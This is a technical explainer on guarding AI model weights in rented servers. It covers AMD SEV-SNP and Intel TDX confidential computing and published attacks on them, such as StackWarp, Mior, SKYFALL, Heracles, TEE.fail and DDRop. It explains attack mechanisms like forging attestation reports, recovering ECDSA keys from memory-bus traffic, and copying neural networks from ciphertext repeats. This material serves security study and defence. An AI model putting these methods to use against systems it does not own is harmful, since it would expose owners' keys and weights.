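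AMD's *Technical Guidance for Mitigating Transient Scheduler Attacks* (2025) explains how two of them work. When a program reads from memory, the processor may predict that the data is in the L1 cache and start the next instructions early. If the data isn't there, those instructions briefly use leftover data, which may belong to another program, before the processor repeats them with the right data. The leftover data can affect how long other instructions take, and an attacker infers it from those times. Unlike in better-known attacks of this sort, the leftover data doesn't change the contents of the cache. In one variant it comes from the L1 cache, and in the other from the store queue, which holds data on its way to memory.

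AMD considers the attacks difficult because the attacker usually has to make the victim repeat the same operation many times. A model that answers requests all day may meet that condition better than most programs. Neither AMD nor Google has reported an attack in practice. *SKYFALL*, a later attack that builds on the same flaws, reads data from confidential VMs, but the attacker must already control privileged software.

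In 2025 AMD said that the processor design used in Turin was not vulnerable, but it has since corrected this. The more control customers have over the machine, the more they have to patch. Google has blocked attacks between virtual machines, but customers must fix leaks inside their own by installing an update from the maker of their operating system and then stopping and starting the virtual machine, since a reboot isn't enough. Customers on Google's Turin-based bare-metal servers must patch their own operating system or hypervisor. An owner of Turin servers must also update the firmware. When The Hacker News published its report on November 12, Debian, a widely used version of Linux, had fixed the newest of the three flaws only in its unstable branch.

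Daniël Trujillo and Mengjia Yan of MIT used another AMD flaw from 2026 to attack a desktop processor from an ordinary user account, according to *快更新！AMD警告新漏洞18分钟读取密码文件* (2026), a Chinese technology news report by 快科技. They read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes per second with 92 percent accuracy. In five of ten attempts they found and read the file that holds the system's password hashes, after 18 minutes on average. Linux now has a patch for the flaw.

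At that speed, copying a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights would take about 800 years. The small LoRA adapter described earlier, with 65,536 weights, would take less than seven hours, though the copy would contain many errors. A 32-byte encryption key would take about six seconds once the attacker had found it. For a large model, the danger is therefore the theft of keys and passwords that give access to the stored weights. An owner can reduce this risk by running users' code and other untrusted programs on a different server from the model.

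### Users, networks and physical access

Users can still time the model's answers on a dedicated server, so the remote attack by Kalyanapu and colleagues would work there too. It might work better, because other customers' programs would not add random delays.

The network also remains shared. Encryption hides a packet's content but not its size or timing, so someone watching a service that streams its answers word by word can estimate how long the answers are. Inside the data centre, servers often load a large model's weights from storage over the network. Nitro servers encrypt traffic among themselves but not traffic to older AWS servers, according to Xebia. An owner who encrypts the weights before storing them doesn't have to depend on the provider to encrypt them in transit.

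Finally, somebody may open the server. Unless memory encryption is on, the weights cross the memory bus in readable form, and a device on the bus can copy them. Encryption makes this harder but does not rule out physical attacks. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes an attack that combines control of the server with a device on the memory bus to replay old encrypted data. A private cage or building reduces the number of people who could install such a device and lets the owner choose them. A customer who rents even a whole server leaves that choice to the provider.

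## How AMD SEV-SNP protects a virtual machine, and how it has been bypassed

A customer who rents a whole server usually still depends on the provider's hypervisor and firmware. AMD designed SEV-SNP, its technology for confidential virtual machines, assuming that both may be hostile. According to *FABRICKED*, by Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, the customer still has to trust the hardware, its microcode (low-level code that controls how a core carries out instructions), the firmware of a small security processor, and the software inside the virtual machine. An attacker may control everything else, including the BIOS (the firmware that prepares the main processor and then starts the operating system).

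### From launch to the release of the weights

To run a language model in a confidential VM, the model's owner prepares an image containing the operating system and the program that runs the model. The owner encrypts the weights with a key that only the owner has and uploads them separately to the provider's storage. The owner sends the key only after receiving proof that the right software is running on a protected machine.

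AMD's Platform Security Processor (PSP) supplies that proof. It is an Arm core on the same chip as the main cores, runs AMD-signed firmware, and starts before the main cores do. According to Dohrmann's *All Your Secrets Belong To Us* (2024), the hypervisor needs the PSP to create a confidential VM, and the PSP also attests, migrates and deletes these VMs.

At launch, the hypervisor loads the owner's image into memory, and the PSP computes a hash of it, called the measurement. A malicious operator can load a different image, such as one with an extra program that copies the weights, but its hash won't match the one the owner expects.

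The PSP keeps its records about the VM in a guest context page, which nothing else on the server should be able to write to. *STALEUS*, by Schlüter and Shinde, explains that this page also records whether the owner allows debugging. If so, the hypervisor can ask the PSP to decrypt or change the VM's memory. Developers need this to find faults, but an owner with secret weights has to keep debugging off.

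Each confidential VM has its own encryption key, which neither the hypervisor nor the VM can read. The memory controller encrypts data on its way to the memory modules and decrypts it on the way back. This prevents both the hypervisor and a thief who removes a memory module from reading the weights in memory. It would also have limited the damage from the KVM bug on DigitalOcean's servers, because the intruder would have found only ciphertext in a confidential VM's pages. However, the ciphertext still leaks some information, and data is not encrypted inside the processor's caches and registers.

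Encryption alone doesn't stop the hypervisor from tampering. The hypervisor controls the nested page table, so it decides which physical page the VM reaches at each address. In AMD's two earlier versions, SEV and SEV-ES, the hypervisor could swap two encrypted pages without knowing what was in them, and the VM would keep running with the wrong data.

SEV-SNP prevents this with the Reverse Map Table (RMP). For every 4-kilobyte page that a VM can use, the table records which VM owns the page and which of the VM's addresses it belongs at. When the VM uses an address, the hardware compares the hypervisor's translation with this entry and blocks the access if they don't match. The processor also checks the table before every write, even one by the hypervisor. The whole server shares one table, which is stored in the main memory it protects, so some of its entries have to protect the table itself.

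Finally, the VM requests an attestation report from the PSP. The report contains the measurement, the debugging setting and the version numbers of the firmware and microcode. The VM can add a short value of its own, usually the fingerprint of a public key it has just created. The PSP signs the report with a chip-specific key that AMD certifies.

The owner checks the signature and the measurement, then encrypts the weight key so that only the matching private key, which exists only in the VM's protected memory, can decrypt it. The operator passes the messages along but can't read them. If the operator has started a modified image or a VM with debugging on, the owner never sends the weight key.

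*Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP* (2024) used the protocol-checking tool Tamarin to examine whether an attacker could misuse the commands SEV-SNP offers to the hypervisor. It was the first formal study of that interface, as far as its authors knew. But most of the attacks that followed exploited the hardware beneath the interface.

### Intel's TDX and SGX

Intel's older technology, SGX, protects only part of a program, called an enclave, so developers have to split their software into protected and unprotected parts. TDX protects a whole virtual machine, as SEV-SNP does. In all three, access checks keep other software out and memory encryption protects against physical attacks (Wilke, 2025, doctoral thesis). SEV-SNP relies mainly on a separate processor, while TDX relies on signed Intel software running on the main cores. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to examine how both companies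 check the connections inside the chip, but they gave up on Intel because its checks are proprietary and undocumented. The lack of similar attacks on TDX is therefore weak evidence that it is safer. *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Intel disclosed critical flaws in its TDX software in November 2026. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used a device on the memory bus to put a TDX virtual machine into debug mode and forge its attestation reports.

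### Side channels and failures of isolation

SEV-SNP's protections keep working during a side-channel attack on a confidential VM, but when isolation fails, one of them has stopped working and the attacker can read or change what is inside the VM. AMD issues fixes for isolation failures, but it excludes many side channels from the attacks SEV-SNP is meant to prevent.

For the owner of a large model, isolation failures and side channels differ mainly in speed. An isolation failure can give the attacker an exact copy of the weights, while a side channel usually leaks a few bytes at a time. Those bytes may be enough if they reveal the weight key, because the operator already stores the encrypted weights and could then decrypt the whole model without attacking the VM again.

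### StackWarp

A program keeps temporary values and return addresses, which tell it where to continue after a function ends, in a region of memory called the stack. A register called the stack pointer marks the current position in the stack. Nearly every function call moves the pointer, so AMD's cores save time with a stack engine that keeps a running count of these moves. An undocumented setting turns the engine on and off, and the two threads of a core share this setting when simultaneous multithreading (SMT) is on.

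*StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) found that the core doesn't keep its two threads synchronised when the stack engine is turned on or off. The hypervisor runs on one thread and the confidential VM on the other. If the hypervisor turns the engine off while the VM is using its stack, the VM's data still reaches memory but the stack pointer doesn't move. When the hypervisor turns the engine back on, the pointer moves by the whole missed amount at once. The attacker can shift the pointer in either direction by a chosen amount, up to 640 bytes in one step. The VM then returns to the wrong place in its program or reads the wrong value.

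The attacker never has to read the VM's memory or get past its encryption. Zhang and colleagues used the shift in four demonstrations:

- They logged in through OpenSSH, a remote-login program, without the right password.
- They gained administrator rights through sudo, which normally asks for a password first.
- They ran their own code in the VM's kernel.
- They made the VM produce one faulty digital signature, from which they calculated its RSA-2048 private key.

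StackWarp is a failure of isolation. An intruder who runs code in the VM's kernel can read the weights as the model's own software does, and so could copy them exactly. Yet AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* gives the flaw a severity score of only 3.2 out of 10, or 4.6 on a newer scale. Both scores assume a small loss of integrity and no loss of confidentiality, which understates an attack that recovered a private key.

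All eight AMD processors that Zhang and colleagues tested, from Zen 1 to Zen 5, had the synchronisation fault. An ordinary co-tenant can't exploit it, because only privileged software such as the hypervisor can change the setting. Turning off SMT stops the attack but slows the processor somewhat. The attestation report shows whether SMT is on, so an owner can require it to be off before releasing the weight key.

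### Attacks on the Reverse Map Table

Researchers at ETH Zurich have published five attacks on the way the PSP works with main memory. Several of them exploit the period when the PSP is filling in the RMP. The RMP protects itself once it is complete, but until then something else has to protect it.

The first of the five, *RMPocalypse* (2025), used a gap in that temporary protection. The main cores could still change part of the table during set-up, and one 8-byte write was enough to undermine the rest. The attack affected every AMD processor generation with SEV-SNP, from Zen 3 to Zen 5. AMD released fixes that October (The Hacker News, 2025).

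The four later attacks tamper with the connections between the PSP and main memory. AMD builds its server processors from several smaller chips and joins them with a network called Infinity Fabric. When the PSP or a main core uses an address, the fabric sends the request either to main memory or to a device such as a graphics card. Each time the server starts, the PSP writes the routing rules for main memory and the BIOS writes the rules for devices.

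#### Fabricked

Schlüter and colleagues first checked whether a server would accept a modified BIOS. They replaced one BIOS module with their own code, and SEV-SNP started as usual. The test was fair because AMD's design doesn't rely on the BIOS being trustworthy.

They then found that the fabric checks the device rules before the memory rules. If a malicious BIOS writes a device rule that covers part of main memory, the PSP's writes to that part are misrouted and don't reach memory. The RMP then stays filled with its initial zeros, without the entries that should protect it. The PSP doesn't detect the failure and reports that SEV-SNP is ready. The hypervisor can then read and write the VM's memory, turn on debugging while the VM runs, and forge attestation reports.

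AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) attributes the flaw to the PSP's firmware, which failed to verify that the routing settings were locked. AMD's summary mentions only some Zen 5 products, but its list of fixes also includes Zen 3 and Zen 4 processors. The flaw's severity score is 5.9. Like StackWarp's, the score includes no loss of confidentiality, although the attack lets the hypervisor read the VM's memory.

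#### BreakFAST and Staleus

BreakFAST redirects the PSP's writes from main memory to devices inside the processor. Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) found in *BREAKFAST* that the hypervisor can change the addresses of these devices, including the power management unit, so that the PSP writes values chosen by the attacker to them. A device may accept commands from the PSP that it would reject from the hypervisor. In a May bulletin, AMD (2026) described a related weakness, a missing lock on certain registers that could let an attacker run code on the PSP. AMD also supplied fixes.

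In Staleus, the PSP's requests go to the right place but return old data. A core often keeps a changed value in its cache before writing it to main memory. Normally, whenever another part of the chip requests that address, the hardware checks the caches and returns the latest value. Schlüter and Shinde found that the hypervisor could turn this check off for the PSP. The PSP then reads old values from main memory, and a core that later writes its cached value to memory can overwrite what the PSP has just written.

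Schlüter and Shinde used this to forge the guest context page and switch on debugging in a VM that had passed attestation. The owner could therefore receive a genuine report showing that debugging was off, release the weight key, and then have the weights stolen. They also injected code into the VM and biased the Linux kernel's random number generator, which could make the keys the VM creates easier to guess. The attack always worked on the two processors they tested, one Zen 4 and one Zen 5. Unlike some other attacks on SEV-SNP, it didn't require the attacker to step through the VM's instructions one by one.

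#### Mior

*Mior* (2026) again uses misrouting, changed to get past the PSP's start-up checks. The researchers believe that the PSP reads back its writes to the RMP to confirm that they arrived. They therefore redirected the PSP's writes to the memory of a graphics card they controlled, which could return the expected values. Start-up finished without an error, but part of the real RMP was still empty, including the entry that protects the RMP itself.

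The hypervisor could then rewrite the table. In the first test, the team turned on debugging in a VM that forbade it. The PSP's debug commands then gave the hypervisor full access to the VM's memory. The attack succeeded in all 1,000 attempts, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). In the second test, the team forged attestation reports. Both tests worked with ciphertext hiding on, an option that stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted memory. Ciphertext hiding doesn't help because the PSP decrypts the data for the attacker.

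The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, and a device such as a GPU, which most servers that run large models already contain. A cloud provider's administrators may control all of these, and so may an intruder who has taken over the server's management controller, which can often replace the BIOS. The team ran the attack on only one processor, a Zen 5 EPYC 9135. It considers Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected but could not test them because it had no way to change the BIOS on such a machine.

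#### What the attacks expose

Fabricked, Staleus and Mior all break the VM's isolation, and any of them can expose the weights in its main memory. An attacker using the debug commands copies one page at a time. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights fills about 34 million pages, so copying it all is slow, but the attacker doesn't have to guess any of the weights. Reading the page that holds the weight key would be quicker. If the model runs on a GPU, the weights may be in the GPU's memory, which the RMP doesn't cover.

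AMD's fix for Fabricked did not prevent Mior, which exploits a separate flaw. Researchers found five attacks in about a year, all on the link between the PSP and main memory, which suggests that they will find more.

### SKYFALL

SKYFALL takes data from the processor's cache without tampering with the RMP. It builds on the Transient Scheduler Attacks described earlier, in which a core briefly uses leftover data and an attacker infers that data from timing.

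Data from a given address can occupy one of several slots in the L1 cache. To avoid checking every slot, the core predicts the slot from a short hash of the address, called a micro-tag. Two addresses can share a micro-tag, so the core sometimes uses data from the wrong slot before it detects the mistake. Earlier attacks used only the micro-tags of virtual addresses, which ordinary programs use. *SKYFALL* shows that the core also computes micro-tags for physical addresses and for its own internal memory. An attacker can therefore choose an ordinary address whose micro-tag matches that of protected data.

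The hypervisor gets a confidential VM's data into the cache by trying to start the VM in a way that is bound to fail. Before the attempt fails, the processor loads part of the VM's saved state, including register values. The processor then skips its usual cleanup, and the hypervisor samples the data left in the cache.

The researchers, from ETH Zurich and Google, recovered register values and a disk-encryption key from a test VM. To make the key easier to recover, they changed the VM's kernel so that it paused while the key was in the registers. A real attacker couldn't change the kernel without changing the measurement. According to The Hacker News, the team responded that a hypervisor can step through an unmodified VM until the key reaches the registers. That is plausible, but harder than the attack the team carried out.

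SKYFALL is a side channel, because encryption and page ownership keep working during the attack. It is more direct than most, since the attacker recovers the data itself instead of inferring it from a pattern of memory use. The attacker can also read some of the VM's memory, but a VM's registers hold at most a few kilobytes at a time, so the main danger to a large model is again the theft of a key, such as the one for the disk that holds the weights.

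### AMD's fixes

AMD distributes fixes in three forms. Microcode changes how the cores behave, SEV firmware runs on the PSP, and platform firmware is a larger package that server makers build into their BIOS updates. These are the main fixes for server processors:

| Attack | What the attacker must control | AMD's fix |
|---|---|---|
| RMPocalypse | Hypervisor | Announced October 2025 |
| StackWarp | Hypervisor, with SMT on | Microcode, July 14, 2025 |
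| Fabricked | Hypervisor and BIOS | Platform firmware, November 26 to December 15, 2025 |
| Staleus | Hypervisor | Platform firmware, November 26 to December 15, 2025 |
| Mior | Hypervisor, BIOS and a device such as a graphics card | SEV firmware, August 12, 2026; platform firmware planned for December 2026 |
| SKYFALL | Hypervisor | Microcode, August 12, 2026; platform firmware planned for November 2026 |

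The dates show when AMD released each fix. A server may remain vulnerable for months afterwards, because the server maker has to prepare a BIOS update and the operator has to install it. For StackWarp, AMD released microcode for Zen 4 servers in July 2025 but the matching platform firmware only in December. Both were available when the researchers published the attack in January 2026. AMD released the fixes for Staleus, listed in its *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access*, in the same Zen 4 and Zen 5 platform firmware as those for Fabricked, so one update installs both.

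The Hacker News reported on November 13, 2026 that platform firmware for the two newest attacks was still to come, and AMD planned to release the fixes for embedded processors later. Operators can update the SEV firmware on a running server, as Dohrmann notes, so they may not have to wait for a new BIOS to install that part of the Mior fix.

### Refusing an unpatched host

The owner can't install any of these fixes, but can refuse to send the weight key to a server that lacks them. Every attestation report includes version numbers for the microcode and the PSP's firmware. The owner sets a minimum for each, and a program that holds the weight key releases the key only if the versions in the report meet those minimums.

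On the main Zen 5 server processors, for instance, AMD tells owners to require microcode version 51 (hexadecimal) or higher against StackWarp and SEV-SNP firmware version 5 or higher against Fabricked. An operator can't fake a newer version with old firmware, because the PSP derives its signing key partly from the version numbers, so old firmware can't produce a newer version's signature.

Owners can't confirm every fix from version numbers alone. For Fabricked on Zen 3 servers, AMD also tells them to check a mitigation bit, a yes-or-no entry that shows whether a particular fix is active. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists another mitigation bit for a flaw that let someone with physical access run their own code on the PSP.

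The minimum also has to rise as new flaws appear, including flaws that no outside researcher has publicised. In a February bulletin, AMD (2026) listed one found by its own staff or hired auditors. A privileged attacker could turn on a debug interface inside the chip and might then read or alter protected data. AMD scored the flaw 8.7 out of 10 for severity, well above StackWarp or Fabricked.

### Forged reports

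All of these checks assume that the report is true. In Mior's second test, the team copied the measurement of a harmless VM into the records of a malicious one. When the malicious VM requested a report, the PSP signed one that described the harmless image. The report therefore had a genuine signature and the measurement an owner would expect.

An owner who received such a report would send the key to the weights to the attacker's VM. That VM could then decrypt the stored weights and send them to the attacker, who would not need to break into the real VM or read its memory.

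Checking the firmware version helps only if a fixed version exists. The forgery that the team demonstrated changed the measurement but not the version numbers, so an owner who requires firmware with the Mior fix can reject a server that lacks it. No such firmware existed before August 2026, so a fully updated server would have passed every check while its operator forged the report. The same will be true of the next flaw of this kind until AMD fixes it. An attacker who can run code on the PSP might falsify even more of the report, because the PSP's firmware writes and signs it.

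A genuine report can also mislead an owner about which machine they are connected to. Many services combine attestation with TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, so that a client can check the server before sending it secrets. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led a study of seven ways to tie the report to the encrypted connection. None of them stopped an attacker from diverting the client to a compromised machine after it had verified a legitimate one, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The flaw affected Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp. An owner who sends a weight key over the same kind of connection could verify a genuine report from a patched server and still send the key to a different machine.

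## What encrypted memory still reveals

An operator who can't decrypt a confidential VM's memory can still study the ciphertext, the encrypted data in the memory modules. Although each piece looks random, today's server processors always encrypt the same value at the same address to the same ciphertext, so anyone who watches an address can tell when an earlier value returns. Researchers have used these repeats to build working substitutes for neural networks and to recover an Intel key that attestation depends on.

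### Deterministic encryption

Cryptographers call this kind of encryption deterministic. Yuan, Liu and colleagues, in *HyperTheft* (2024), give two reasons why servers use it. First, programs jump around in memory, so the processor has to be able to decrypt any small block without reading the blocks around it. Second, a scheme that produces a new ciphertext for every write needs a counter for every block, and in a server with a large memory the counters would take up a lot of space and slow down access. AMD's SEV family, Intel's TDX, Arm's CCA and the server version of Intel's SGX all use deterministic encryption.

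SEV-SNP encrypts memory in blocks of 16 bytes. For a value *v* at address *a*, the memory controller computes the ciphertext *c* in two steps:

*m = T(a)*

*c = P(v ⊕ m) ⊕ m*

The function *T* turns the address into a mask *m*, and *P* is the AES cipher with the VM's own key. XOR (⊕) compares two strings of bits position by position and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. The mask makes the same value encrypt differently at different addresses, so an attacker can't find two copies of a page by searching for matching ciphertext. But nothing in the formula changes with time, and the masks stay the same for as long as the VM exists, as Schlüter, Wech and Shinde point out in *Heracles* (2025).

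A toy version with blocks of four bits shows what an observer can learn. Suppose the mask is 0110 for address A and 1001 for address B, and *P* turns 0101 into 1100, 0010 into 0111, and 1010 into 0100. A program makes four writes:

| Write | Address | Value *v* | *v ⊕ m* | *P(v ⊕ m)* | Ciphertext *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0011 | 0101 | 1100 | 1010 |
| 2 | A | 0011 | 0101 | 1100 | 1010 |
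| 3 | A | 0100 | 0010 | 0111 | 0001 |
| 4 | B | 0011 | 1010 | 0100 | 1101 |

The observer sees only the addresses and the last column. The first two ciphertexts match, and *P* never turns two different inputs into the same output, so the program must have written the same value twice. The third ciphertext is different, so the value then changed. The observer doesn't learn what any of the values were, and can't tell that the fourth write stored the same value as the first.

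In a real system, each block holds 16 bytes, enough for eight 16-bit numbers, and its ciphertext repeats only if all eight are unchanged.

Repeated ciphertext is most useful to an attacker who knows the program. Suppose a cryptographic program works through a private key one bit at a time and writes to the same address after each bit. It writes the old value again if the bit is 0 and a new value if the bit is 1. The program takes the same time and uses the same addresses either way, so it follows AMD's advice to write constant-time code. But the ciphertext at that address stays the same after each 0 and changes after each 1, so an observer can read off the key.

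The first attack of this kind on SEV-SNP was *CipherLeaks* (2021), according to Schlüter and colleagues. Just before a VM pauses, the processor saves its registers to the same place in memory each time. An attacker could build a dictionary of register values and their ciphertexts, then look up each new ciphertext in it. AMD responded by mixing a fresh random number into the registers before every save, so that equal values no longer produce equal ciphertexts. This protects only the registers, and encryption of the rest of the VM's memory remained deterministic.

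AMD's design also let the hypervisor read a VM's ciphertext, which Intel's and Arm's did not. An operator of AMD servers could therefore carry out these attacks with software alone.

### Copying a neural network from repeats

This method can reveal information about a model's weights through the intermediate results computed from them. A program writes the weights to memory once and then only reads them, so the ciphertext at their addresses never changes and the observer has nothing to compare. But the program also writes intermediate results, often many times to the same address. Suppose a program multiplies each input by a weight and stores the running total of the products after every step. When a product is zero, the total stays the same, and so does its ciphertext.

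Yuan and colleagues were the first to steal models in this way. They could not calculate the weights directly, because the repeats come from intermediate results and don't reveal every weight. Even a few wrong weights can reduce a network to random guessing. An attacker who doesn't know the network's structure also can't tell which step of the computation caused which repeat.

They therefore try to reproduce the network's behaviour with a substitute model, even if its weights differ from the original's. They use a hyper-network, a neural network that outputs weights for another network. It takes a trace of all the repeats during one run of the victim and produces weights for the substitute, which may have a different structure from the victim.

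The attacker needs to know only the type of input the victim model takes and the type of task it performs, for example that a medical network sorts chest X-rays into classes. In that case, the attacker also needs some chest X-rays, but these can show benign cases and don't have to include the diseases the model recognises. The attacker sends no queries and only records what happens when other people use the model.

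The attack needs only one recorded run if the victim model outputs a yes-or-no answer or a number. If the model chooses among an unknown number of classes, the attack splits the task into yes-or-no questions and needs one substitute model and at least one recorded run for each class. The hyper-network can also produce several sets of weights from the same recorded run, and a majority vote among the resulting models is more accurate than a single model.

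In tests, Yuan and colleagues generated more than 8,000 sets of weights, which achieved 77 to 97 percent accuracy on test data. The targeted models included a ResNet image classifier and a Transformer, and the data included chest X-rays and ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The attack worked on several versions of PyTorch, the most popular software for neural networks, and on models that the Glow compiler had turned into stand-alone programs.

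The result is a working copy rather than the original weights, and it is not functionally equivalent to the original in Jagielski and colleagues' strict sense. Yuan and colleagues measured the copy's accuracy. On a balanced yes-or-no task, where guessing is right half the time, a copy with 77 percent accuracy would be mediocre, while one with 97 percent might compete with the original.

Even a mediocre copy of a model helps with other attacks. Yuan and colleagues used their copies to better guess which examples had been in the victim model's training data. They also used them to find weights where flipping a few bits would ruin the victim model's answers.

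The method would be hard to apply to a large language model. One substitute for each token in the model's vocabulary could mean 100,000 substitutes or more, and a single substitute of similar size to the original would require the hyper-network to produce billions of weights. The published tests covered classification and the prediction of numbers, so a company's fraud detector is a more realistic target than its chatbot.

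### Testing guesses with Heracles

HyperTheft works only when the victim happens to write the same value twice, but Heracles lets a hostile hypervisor test guesses about values that never repeat. It uses the hypervisor's ability to move a VM's pages elsewhere in physical memory, which providers need in order to manage memory efficiently. The hypervisor doesn't have the VM's key, so it asks a more privileged component, such as AMD's security processor, to move the page. The memory controller then re-encrypts the page with the masks for its new addresses.

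The hypervisor also delivers data to the VM, such as network packets, so it can place values of its choice in the VM's memory. In the toy example, suppose a secret at address A has the ciphertext 1010. The attacker guesses that the secret is 0011 and sends that value to the VM, which stores it at address B with the ciphertext 1101. The attacker then has the two pages swapped. If the guess's ciphertext at address A is 1010, the guess was right. Otherwise, the attacker tries another value.

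Guessing a random 16-byte block this way would take 2¹²⁷ attempts on average, which is impossible in practice. Schlüter and colleagues therefore looked for moments when only a small part of a block is unknown. Programs often copy data, and the hypervisor can force a common copying instruction to proceed one byte at a time. If the attacker already knows the rest of the block, each new byte leaves only 256 possibilities to try, so recovering all 16 bytes takes at most 4,096 guesses.

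They used this and related methods to recover cryptographic keys, a web server's session cookies, and passwords typed into sudo and bash, two standard Linux programs. They also read kernel memory from the VM.

Recovering the weights of a large model in this way would take far longer than recovering a password. A 16-bit model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 billion bytes, and the attacker might have to move pages many times for each byte. But confirming a correct guess takes only one comparison. If the owner uses a public base model, a hypervisor could in principle identify it by testing a few blocks from each likely candidate, then find out which blocks the owner's fine-tuning had changed, but not their new values.

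Schlüter and colleagues reported Heracles to AMD in January 2025. In May AMD published a new version of the SEV-SNP specification that restricts page moves. AMD described it as a feature update, not as a response to Heracles. The restriction makes Heracles harder but also limits how a provider can manage memory, for example when resizing a running VM.

### Ciphertext hiding

AMD's broader defence is ciphertext hiding, an option on its Zen 5 server processors that stops the hypervisor from reading a VM's encrypted memory. Without the ciphertext, the hypervisor can't detect repeats or check guesses, so the option blocks the software versions of CipherLeaks, HyperTheft and Heracles. Earlier defences don't stop Heracles because they dealt with particular leaks and left the ciphertext visible.

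Schlüter and colleagues could not measure how much the option slows a server, because their Zen 5 machines lacked the hardware, firmware or BIOS support needed to turn it on. A model's owner therefore can't assume that every Zen 5 host has it on.

Ciphertext hiding controls who may read the ciphertext but doesn't change how the processor computes it. The deterministically encrypted data still crosses the memory bus, where an attached device can record it.

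### Devices on the memory bus

Such a device is a memory interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. A passive interposer only records the traffic, while an active one changes it. Four attacks published in 2025 and 2026 used cheap ones:

| Attack | Type of memory | Cost | What the device does |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | About $1,000 | Records traffic |
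| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under $50 | Redirects addresses |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Records traffic |
| DDRop | DDR5 | $159 in parts | Discards writes |

WireTap and Battering RAM came a few weeks before TEE.fail. They work only on DDR4, an older memory standard, while the latest confidential VMs run on servers with DDR5. SecurityWeek quotes the TEE.fail researchers as calling this difference critical, because DDR5 gave them access to TDX and to SEV-SNP with ciphertext hiding.

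By watching the traffic of SGX enclaves, WireTap's operators could produce attestation reports that looked genuine. Battering RAM goes further by interfering with the address signals so that two addresses lead to the same place in memory. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, explains that a server checks for such duplicates when it starts, but Battering RAM creates them only afterwards. An attacker can then copy ciphertext from one region to another or put old ciphertext back. This allowed the researchers to read and write an enclave's memory in plaintext on SGX and to falsify attestation on SEV-SNP.

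KU Leuven (2025), the university where part of the Battering RAM team works, says that the attack leaves no trace.

### TEE.fail

Earlier work put the cost of equipment for recording memory traffic at about $170,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built theirs for less than $1,000 from second-hand parts, including an outdated logic analyser, which records digital signals.

An Intel server needs at least eight memory modules to run TDX or SGX, which gives it 16 channels of DDR5 memory, and the cheap interposer could record only one. To get round this, the team controlled the server's operating system, as a hostile operator would, and used it to place the data they wanted on that channel. They flushed the caches so that the data had to travel to and from memory. The Hacker News reports that they also had to slow down the memory bus.

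They attacked ECDSA, a widely used method for digital signatures. To sign a message whose hash is *h*, the signer picks a random number *k*, uses it once, and publishes two numbers, *r* and *s*. The signer derives *r* from *k*, and calculates *s* from

*s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod n*

where *d* is the private key and *n* is a public constant. Anyone who learns *k* can rearrange the equation to get the key:

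*d = r⁻¹(sk − h) mod n*

The program that computes *r* processes *k* a few bits at a time. It first fills a table with the result for each possible group of bits, then looks up the result for each group in *k*. The interposer records the ciphertext of every entry as the program fills the table. When the program later reads an entry, the attacker recognises the ciphertext and learns which bits of *k* were used, without having to break AES. If the program handles four bits at a time, the table has 16 entries, and 64 look-ups reveal all of a 256-bit *k*.

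Chuang and colleagues recovered an attestation key from a single signature on an Intel server that Intel's own service rated as fully up to date. With that key, they could sign any TDX or SGX report on any processor. They also got a language model service running outside any TEE to pass NVIDIA's attestation by presenting a report from a GPU in another computer.

On AMD, the researchers recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a standard cryptographic library, inside a confidential VM on a Zen 5 processor. Ciphertext hiding did not prevent this because they read the ciphertext from the memory bus. The keys belonged to a program in the VM, so this part of the attack did not let them forge AMD's attestation reports. It does show that a confidential VM can leak a secret it uses repeatedly, even when its code is constant-time.

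Better protection for attestation keys would not solve the whole problem on Intel either. Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret, a blockchain network that uses SGX to keep its transactions private, without needing the stolen attestation key. They took one computer's private key directly from its enclave and used it to obtain the master key shared by all the network's computers.

Nobody has yet used TEE.fail to copy a model, and the weights are a poor target for it. The program doesn't look them up in a small table whose entries the attacker can recognise, and a large model's weights are spread over many memory channels. If the model runs on a GPU, the weights cross the main memory bus only while the model loads.

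### DDRop

The other three attacks read or redirect ciphertext. DDRop, which De Meulemeester and colleagues disclosed in September 2026, prevents new data from being written. When the processor sends a write command, the device can introduce an error into it, so the memory module rejects it. The device then blocks the module's error signal, and the processor continues as if the write had succeeded. The next time the processor reads that address, it gets the old data.

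The old data decrypts correctly because the VM's key and the mask for that address have not changed. The processor can't detect that the data is old because the encryption lacks freshness, a guarantee that data read from memory is the latest version written there.

De Meulemeester and colleagues paid $159 per device for parts when they ordered enough for ten. That figure excludes assembly and development, but they have published the designs. The device runs at the memory's full speed, which makes it harder to notice than earlier DDR5 interposers. An attacker needs a few minutes of physical access to the server to install it and can do the rest through software, provided they also control the hypervisor and the BIOS.

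On TDX, the attack gave the researchers access to all of the server's memory. Intel's TDX software keeps each VM's page tables in encrypted memory, and when it adds a page to a table, it first fills the page with empty entries. DDRop discards those writes. The page keeps its old contents, which the attacker has prepared so that they decrypt to entries of the attacker's choice. The attacker's own VM can then reach any physical address. This step worked every time, and it led to two further attacks:

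- In TDX's default mode, the attacker's VM can overwrite the encrypted settings of another customer's VM. It doesn't have that VM's key, so the new settings decrypt to random bits, and each attempt has a 50 percent chance of turning debugging on. The hypervisor can then copy the victim's memory in readable form and put the original settings back. The victim keeps running, and its attestation status doesn't change.
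- The attacker can also replace the measurement of their own VM with that of a legitimate one. TDX then issues a valid report for a VM that contains a back door. This works even in TDX's optional stronger mode, which stops one VM from tampering with another's data.

As with Mior on AMD servers, a model's owner could lose the weights through either attack.

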